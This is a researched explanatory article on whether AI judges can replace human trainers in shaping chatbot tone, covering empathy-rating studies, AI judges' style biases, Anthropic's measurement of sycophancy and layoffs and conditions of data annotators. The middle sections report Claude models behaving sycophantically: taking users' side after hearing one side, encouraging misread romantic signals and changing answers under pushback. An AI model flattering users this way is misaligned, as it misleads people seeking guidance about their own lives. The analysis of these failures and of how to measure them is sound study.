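Kumar and colleagues also gave their support conversations to three language models. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* mostly reports results from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the annotators' questions and a few worked examples. Gemini's median agreement with the experts across the 21 components of empathy was 0.60, on the scale where 0 is chance. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 for the crowdworkers.

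This comparison slightly favours the model. The researchers compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other one pair at a time. An expert would probably also agree better with the median of several colleagues than with any one of them. Even so, the model was clearly closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were, and it tended to do well on the same components as the experts.

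The model did best where a judgement depends on something visible in the text. Agreement was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, and 0.74 on whether they gave practical advice. The model was weakest on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, which a company would badly want a judge to catch. Agreement there fell to 0.17, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The experts considered the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive, for example, because it turned one person's trouble into something everybody feels.

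Agreement with experts may also be the wrong target. For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine components, the crowdworkers' ratings matched those people's better than the experts' did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers point out that the crowdworkers and support-seekers may have been generous in the same way. But a judge that closely imitates experts could still be a poor guide to whether someone felt comforted. People wrote all the supportive messages in the study, so it doesn't show how well models judge the long, polished messages of sympathy that chatbots write.

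Besides ratings of empathy, a company needs to know which reply a judge will prefer, and here the evidence is less favourable to AI judges. MultiPref, the dataset that Findeis and colleagues used to compare experts with non-experts, also includes votes from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how strongly each group's votes favoured the five traits on which the groups differed most, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as before.

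| Trait of the reply | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

The model's votes favoured the same traits as people's votes, but more strongly. The difference was small for length, where the model almost matched the non-experts, and larger for formal language and bold text. A chatbot trained on the model's votes would probably be somewhat stiffer and more heavily formatted than one trained on people's.

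Simpler rules of thumb could again explain the difference, as Findeis and colleagues suggest, and so could more consistent voting, since fatigue doesn't affect a model after hundreds of comparisons. The measurement may also favour AI annotators. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which reply was more formal or better structured, and two language models may judge formality more like each other than like people. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, so the size of these gaps may not apply to current judges.

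### Recognising a chatbot's writing

In November 2026, Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?* reported that people were more reliable than language models at telling human writing from chatbot writing. This result, from Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, might seem to count heavily against AI judges. Ten people and six models judged 140 self-descriptions in German, half written by people and half by seven chatbots. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* gives the average accuracy as 83.14% for people and 66.90% for the models.

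People and the models each identified 95% of the human texts, but people identified 71% of the chatbots' texts and the models only 38%. Most of the models' errors were chatbot texts that they mistook for human ones.

This has some bearing on judging manner, because Project Lily's reviewers have to mark down "AI-speak", and a judge that takes most chatbot prose for human writing may not notice much of it. But the reviewers already know that a chatbot wrote the reply. Their job is to say whether it suits the user, and someone who is very good at spotting chatbots could still be bad at judging a message of condolence.

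People also relied a good deal on length, which has little to do with tact. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), they noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer, more analytical and more stilted. When the researchers compared texts of similar length, people's accuracy fell to 74.29%, while the models' hardly changed, at 67.38%. In the same study, the models were slightly better than people at estimating writers' personalities. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.33 with the writers' own questionnaires, compared with 0.28 for the human judges.

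People are not always better than machines at detecting machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish news articles written by language models from those written by people. In *TURING* (2026), two automatic detection tools reached 88% accuracy, clearly above the human annotators. Whether people or machines do better therefore depends heavily on the kind of text and on whether the machine is a general-purpose model or a tool built for detection.

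### Counting sycophancy in real conversations

AI judges can also analyse the chatbot's behaviour after release. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of a million conversations on Claude's website in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 of these in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, on matters such as health, careers, relationships and money.

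Another classifier measured sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic intentions into ordinary friendliness.

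These percentages depend on the accuracy of the grader, which was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says its staff revised the grader's instructions repeatedly and checked a small subset of its verdicts by hand. To protect privacy, they checked only conversations that users had agreed to share by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People who click are unusual, so the grader may work less well on everyone else's conversations. The post doesn't report how often the grader and the staff agreed.

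The missing figure matters most for the low percentage. Suppose 5% of conversations are really sycophantic, and the grader catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then report:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%

That is close to Anthropic's 9%, even though the true rate is 5% and more than half of the flags are wrong. With the same error rates, a reported 25% would imply a true rate of about 27%. So relationships probably do differ from the average, but the average could be quite inaccurate.

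The figure for spirituality has a different problem, because the grader may make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Suppose a devout user asks whether to go on a pilgrimage, and Claude answers within the user's faith without questioning it. A grader that looks for frankness and pushback might label this sycophantic, though many readers would consider it tactful. To check this, several people who know the subject would need to label the same conversations independently, as the experts did for Kumar and colleagues. Anthropic could then compare how often the grader agrees with them with how often they agree with each other.

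Anthropic chose to work on relationships rather than spirituality because relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. They made up 12% of the requests for guidance, and the classifier flagged 25% of these as sycophantic. That is about 1,100 conversations, or roughly a third of all those flagged.

Users' behaviour helped to explain the fault. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. (These two rates imply an overall figure of about 10%, not 9%, so they may come from a slightly different sample.)

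Jin and colleagues had treated a user's objection as a reason to rewrite the reply. Anthropic often treated it as pressure that Claude should have resisted. Either interpretation can be right. The woman who wrote "Skip the pep talk" knew what she wanted, but a man who insists that his girlfriend is "definitely gaslighting" him may be wrong about her. Both messages are objections, so a company needs a standard other than users' reactions to tell them apart.

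Anthropic created synthetic conversations about relationships based on the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two replies to each, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written constitution. This was part of the training for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

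To test the new models, the company had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved on other subjects. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and an older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 explained that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

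Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since many other things changed between the models and it had no version trained without that data. Claude was used to write the replies, grade them in training and measure the result, so any subtle flattery that Claude models don't recognise would probably remain after training and go undetected in the test.

### Inherited tastes

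Most AI judges are themselves chatbots that learned from trainers' comparisons, so critics argue that they may pass on those trainers' tastes, including a preference for long and agreeable replies. The judges may also favour writing that resembles their own.

The objection is serious because a shared bias doesn't average out. Suppose 55% of users prefer a casual reply to a formal one, a score gap of 0.20 in its favour. Careless clicks by trainers would shrink that gap without reversing it. But an AI judge with a bias of 0.50 towards formality would shift the gap to −0.30 and pick the casual reply only 43% of the time. A million more comparisons by the same judge would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A hundred trainers also have biases, but at least some of those point in different directions and partly cancel out.

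In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the same traits as people did. This is consistent with the idea that AI judges inherit human tastes, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also prefer structured replies for unrelated reasons or because they are often better.

The evidence that judges favour their own style is weaker here. Findeis and colleagues used a Gemini model to label the traits of Gemini's replies and found some bias specific to the model family, but not enough to change their main results. Labelling a trait is a narrower task than choosing the better reply, so it may leave less room for favouritism. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the models in the German study were no better at recognising their own texts than other texts, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. However, a judge can prefer familiar phrasing without recognising its source. The simplest precaution is to use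 judges from several companies and check whether they agree.

Defenders of AI judges reply that their standard is at least written down. Anyone at the company can read a principle and argue about it, whereas a reward model built from trainers' clicks contains preferences that nobody put into words. A written standard is also much easier to change. A company can edit the principle and run the judge on all the old pairs again, which takes only computing time, instead of paying trainers to redo the comparisons.

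*Open Character Training* gives some idea of how well a written standard can override a model's existing preferences. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one and adopt it without naming it. An AI judge inferred the choice from the reply. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score, as used in chess, for each trait. Before training, Llama tended to be colloquial, Qwen more methodical and formal, and Gemma more excitable. Training with the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

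Training based on about ten written statements made three different models much more alike. But all three had learned from GLM's replies, so they may have converged on GLM's version of a loving assistant. The constitution describes what the researchers wanted, but it doesn't determine how a model will interpret "gentle" or "respectful", and you can't learn that from reading it.

A company can learn more by testing the judge with pairs of replies that differ in only one respect. If the principle is brevity and the judge still picks the longer of two equivalent replies, an inherited taste is probably affecting its choice. Maiya and colleagues ran a similar test on whole personas. They found that the flourishing and loving constitutions both made models less arrogant, but that the flourishing one led to less sycophancy. They recommend using such results to adjust a constitution's wording, and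 had already revised their own after testing early models.

### Which jobs remain with people

Writing examples is the most automated of trainers' four jobs. Maiya and colleagues wrote only the constitutions and some of the prompts by hand, and language models wrote every reply. Much of the work of judging replies can also be automated, at least for qualities with visible signs in the text, such as whether a reply asks a question or gives advice. Kumar and colleagues' result for dismissed emotions suggests that people should still judge some of the less visible qualities, or at least check the AI judge regularly.

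Setting the standard now takes fewer hours but has more influence. A trainer who misjudges one reply adds one bad comparison, while a careless sentence in a constitution affects every comparison a judge makes with it. For example, somebody should test the humorous persona's instruction to bring levity to serious topics on a few messages from grieving users before training. Language models can help draft principles, but a person still has to decide whether a company wants a chatbot that jokes with grieving users.

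The hardest job to hand over to an AI judge is noticing faults that nobody has listed, because a judge mostly looks for what its instructions mention. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy because Anthropic already knew about it. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated replies to therapy patients without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and 30 of the clinicians also wrote comments. They tended to find the model's replies well written and structured, but also generic, impersonal and at times excessively empathetic. Some thought the advice challenged patients too little and might encourage them to keep avoiding what they feared. An AI judge with a checklist for empathy could have given the same replies full marks.

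Software can do part of this job. The toolkit by Findeis and colleagues can have a language model read pairs of replies, suggest what distinguishes them, group similar suggestions and test each one on the data. It might find that a new version of a chatbot flatters more than the old one, even if nobody had asked about flattery. Users had already noticed that two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one released to the public and one entered in Chatbot Arena, seemed different. The researchers compared them using their standard list of traits and found that the Arena version was wordier and more enthusiastic in almost every pair of replies.

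Such a tool can find a difference, but it can't determine whether it is a fault. Findeis and colleagues note that flawed personality training led OpenAI's models to mention goblins far too often. Presumably no one had thought to write a principle about goblins. An automatic comparison with the previous version could well have flagged the change, but someone at OpenAI would then have had to decide how many mentions were acceptable.

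## Whether the trainers' role is temporary

Language models can now write example replies and judge many of the results, which should reduce companies' need for trainers. Some companies made large cuts in 2025, but OpenAI was still taking on hundreds of people for Project Lily in September 2026.

### From model answers to scoring rules

A column on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *AI「大躍進」時 打工人訓練模型只為取代自己？*, follows one worker through the change. The columnist calls her Miss A to protect her identity. She joined the team behind Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, during a hiring rush in 2023, and later moved to Alibaba's AI division.

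In 2023 and 2024 the work was mostly "teaching AI to talk like a person". Staff wrote example answers by hand to requests as different as a piece of fiction and today's date, and the chatbot learned to imitate them. This required a lot of people but little technical skill.

Then chatbots began to use tools. An early chatbot asked for a restaurant might invent a name, while a newer one has to find the user on a map, search a restaurant app and weigh ratings against distance. To check this work, a trainer has to read code and follow the chatbot's reasoning, as well as judge whether its sentences sound natural.

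In 2024 and 2025 the big Chinese companies moved to automatic evaluation. Staff designed scoring rules, AI judges applied them, and the companies began laying off the people who had done the earlier work.

This is the most direct account of AI judges replacing trainers, but it comes from one anonymous worker and gives no figure for job losses. It also suggests that pressure to cut costs was a second cause. Miss A's employers first dismissed staff from the expansion years who had ordinary degrees, weak performance reviews or high salaries, then hired graduates and interns from better universities for less money. Replacing a trainer with a lower-paid graduate doesn't automate the job. At Alibaba, managers whose bosses wanted a 10% cut would make it 20%, whatever the work required.

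The columnist adds that China's AI industry still needs more people overall. But Miss A says she and her colleagues privately think they won't be able to find work in a few years.

### The cuts at xAI and Google

On 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI emailed staff that it was shrinking its team of general "AI tutors", who helped train the chatbot Grok. At least 500 people lost their jobs, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, citing Business Insider. xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November.

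xAI attributed the September layoffs to a shift towards specialists, not to automation. The next day, it announced that it would "immediately surge our Specialist AI tutor team by 10x" and was recruiting in fields such as finance and medicine. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company had added about 700 people to its annotation team since February. The layoffs therefore reversed most of that hiring, but the team may still have been larger than at the start of the year.

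Demand for specialists may not have lasted either. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, claims that by June 2026 xAI had paused hiring for the team that trains Grok. I have found no confirmation, so the claim deserves little weight.

Google's cuts were smaller, and the reasons for them are less clear. Goreja (2025), citing WIRED, reports that more than 200 contractors who rated, rewrote and tested replies from Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Most worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Since 2023 Google had been building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers, so the workforce included people who might be hired for their sense of tone.

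According to Tom's Hardware, some of the contractors heard that their project was in a "ramp-down", while others thought they were cut for complaining about pay and conditions. Some feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them. These explanations could all be true, since a company that needs fewer trainers may choose to cut those who complain. The cuts left most of the workforce in place. A Guardian investigation, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli quotes in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, found that GlobalLogic supplied Google with thousands of such workers.

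Neither set of cuts shows how much less work companies are putting into how their chatbots talk, because the workers had other tasks too. xAI's tutors also categorised and explained raw data for Grok, and Google's raters worked on its search summaries as well as its chatbot, Gemini.

### What the growth figures count

The most widely quoted evidence of rising demand comes from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) found in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that freelancers' earnings there from AI data annotation and labelling were 154% higher in 2025 than in 2024, counting only US demand. Fortune (2025) had already listed annotation among Upwork's fastest-growing data skills for 2024.

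A rise of 154% means that earnings were about two and a half times as high, which could reflect better pay as well as more work. The percentage also does not show how much freelancers earned in total. Upwork's researchers considered any skill that earned freelancers at least $100,000 over the year, so a rise from about $40,000 to $100,000 would have qualified. They conclude that their findings "challenge the narrative that AI will replace broad categories of work". Upwork has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it makes its money from freelance work.

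Forecasts for the whole industry are no more specific. An AFP report reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP* cites an estimate by the consultancy Grand View Research that data labelling was worth $3.8 billion in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years, which implies growth of about 35% a year. But the total includes teaching self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians, so it could grow quickly even if nobody paid trainers to shape how chatbots talk.

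Much of the existing work is of that kind. A researcher writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that most of the data workers she interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones and vending machines. Specialists with advanced qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but specialist tasks were rare.

Project Lily is better evidence about how chatbots talk than any of these figures, because its reviewers work mainly on tone. Cox describes outside contractors as an important and overlooked part of how chatbots improve. OpenAI had access to capable AI judges by 2026 and still chose to pay hundreds of people to criticise ChatGPT's replies, though this doesn't show that it will always need them. Their ratings and written criticisms would be useful for training or testing an AI judge, but OpenAI hasn't said that it uses them that way.

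### How the work can shrink and grow at once

A company can need fewer people for each reply and still employ more people in total. Trainers can compare more replies in an hour than they can write, and staff who write scoring rules can cover still more, because an AI judge can apply one rule to millions of replies. People then spend much of their time checking whether the judge applies the rules correctly.

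The number of checks hardly depends on how many replies the judge rates. Suppose a company wants to know how often trainers agree with its AI judge, with a margin of error of e. If the true rate is p, it needs a random sample of about this size for 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For an agreement rate of 80% and a margin of error of three percentage points, the required sample is about 683 pairs of replies, whether the judge has rated a hundred thousand pairs or ten million.

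But one overall figure could hide serious failures. A judge might do well on emails and badly on bereavement, so the company might check 40 kinds of conversation separately and repeat the checks each month as the chatbot and its guidelines change. If each check takes three minutes and a full-time trainer works 1,800 hours a year, this would take about nine full-time trainers. The table compares this workload with making every comparison by hand at the same speed.

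| Comparisons needed per year | People needed to make them by hand | People needed to check an AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 million | 28 | 9 |
| 10 million | 278 | 9 |

On these invented numbers, the company with ten million comparisons could lay off most of its trainers. The smallest company would do better to keep making its comparisons by hand. If the company wanted three opinions on each reply, as it might for something as contested as tact, it would need 27 people instead of nine. Adding languages or changing the guidelines more often would also create more work.

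A company may spend the money it saves on different trainers. The work Miss A describes moved from natural-sounding sentences to code and reasoning, and xAI said it wanted scientists and doctors in place of generalists. If 500 programmers replace 500 generalists, total employment stays the same, but the number of people working on tone may fall sharply. Annotation could therefore boom while manual tuning declines.

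People still do the older kinds of work. Project Lily's reviewers rate and criticise individual replies, and somebody with a good ear for tone has to write the example that shows an AI judge what "not patronising" means. But a company that needed a thousand people to write model answers in 2023 probably needs far fewer to maintain the rules.

### What the people involved expect

Many of the people making predictions about this work have a stake in it. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, predicted in an interview with CBS News that training AI agents would become "the largest job category in the world". His company makes money by recruiting people for that work. Christine Cruzvergara of Handshake, a rival recruiter, called these "some of the fastest-growing jobs out there".

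Her claim is much easier to believe than his. 田 cites a Business Insider estimate of at least several hundred thousand data annotators worldwide. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online workers of all kinds. Even a million annotators would be less than 1% of the lower figure. Foody's examples of Mercor's hires, chess champions and wine hobbyists, also have more to do with knowledge than with manner.

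Casilli, who interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries for a book, has no commercial interest in supplying trainers. He told AFP that new generative models will need human-verified data "for as long as it's based on automated learning". He may well be right, but his prediction would hold even if only a small permanent staff remained.

Some trainers think the AI they train will replace them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers and 36% believed it would replace them. AWU-CWA, a union that organises such workers, distributed the survey through worker networks and social media, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer.

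The trainers who spoke to CBS were calmer, but they were mostly discussing their original professions. Mike Prokop, an anaesthesiologist, pointed out that "it still takes a person to put a breathing tube in". That is a good reason to expect hospitals to keep employing him, but it isn't evidence that Mercor will still need him once a model has learned what he knows.

### Conditions that make ratings worse

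The case for keeping human trainers depends on their judging carefully, and many trainers say their working conditions make that difficult. One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. In the union survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks had estimated times thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The two sources overlap, because the Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic staff and GlobalLogic was also one of the largest employers in the survey.

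A trainer can compare two short replies about a burnt sauce in ten minutes, but may need longer to notice that a chatbot has become steadily more flattering over a long conversation. At about 240 words a minute, reading a dozen 200-word replies would take the full ten minutes, leaving no time to think about them.

Haste does more damage when trainers all take the same shortcut. Suppose 60% of trainers who read carefully prefer a candid reply to a longer, flattering one. Those in a hurry tend to pick the longer reply, so only 30% of them choose the candid one. If half the votes come from each group, the candid reply gets 45% and loses. Collecting more votes won't correct this, just as it won't correct a biased AI judge. A company could measure the effect by giving the same replies to some trainers with the time limit and to others without it.

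Poor instructions make shortcuts more tempting. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said their employers regularly gave them tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A worker quoted in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, which summarises a later Guardian article, complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". The article's writer, who had worked as a rater, also found the deadlines too short.

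Insecure pay can also affect what people are willing to say. Fairwork (2025), a project based partly at the Oxford Internet Institute, surveyed 776 online gig workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. The sample included translators and other freelancers as well as data annotators, and wasn't meant to be representative. Of those surveyed, 31.2% had at some point not been paid for work, and 40% didn't know of any way to appeal against decisions. A trainer in that position has good reason to give the rating she believes the client expects, even if she thinks the guidelines are wrong.

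Piece rates create a similar problem, because a worker who reads long guidelines carefully earns less per hour. Remotasks, one of the 16 platforms Fairwork assessed, has started paying workers for time spent loading and reviewing a task before annotating it. Paying for this time seems a cheap way to get better judgements.

Secrecy about the client makes tone especially hard to judge, because a joke that suits a companion app may be terrible in a bank's chatbot. SlashGear's writer never knew whose AI product the work was for, and Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that labellers often don't know whom or what their work is for. Detailed guidelines can supply some of the missing context. Project Lily's reviewers have the advantage of knowing that they are working on ChatGPT.

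Even trainers who notice a fault may have no way to report it. Some workers told the union's researchers they were frustrated that they couldn't give the nuanced feedback that might improve the AI tool. This wastes their ability to notice faults that nobody has listed. High turnover probably wastes experience too, since respondents had typically been with their current employer for only a year.

The emotional strain is harder to connect to the quality of ratings. The GlobalLogic worker with the ten-minute tasks described anxiety and panic attacks, and said her employer gave her no mental health support. Miss A, whose boss at Alibaba called for 14-hour days, six days a week, used to think of herself as an emotional person. When a young colleague phoned in tears because she couldn't finish her work, Miss A started reassigning the tasks instead of comforting her.
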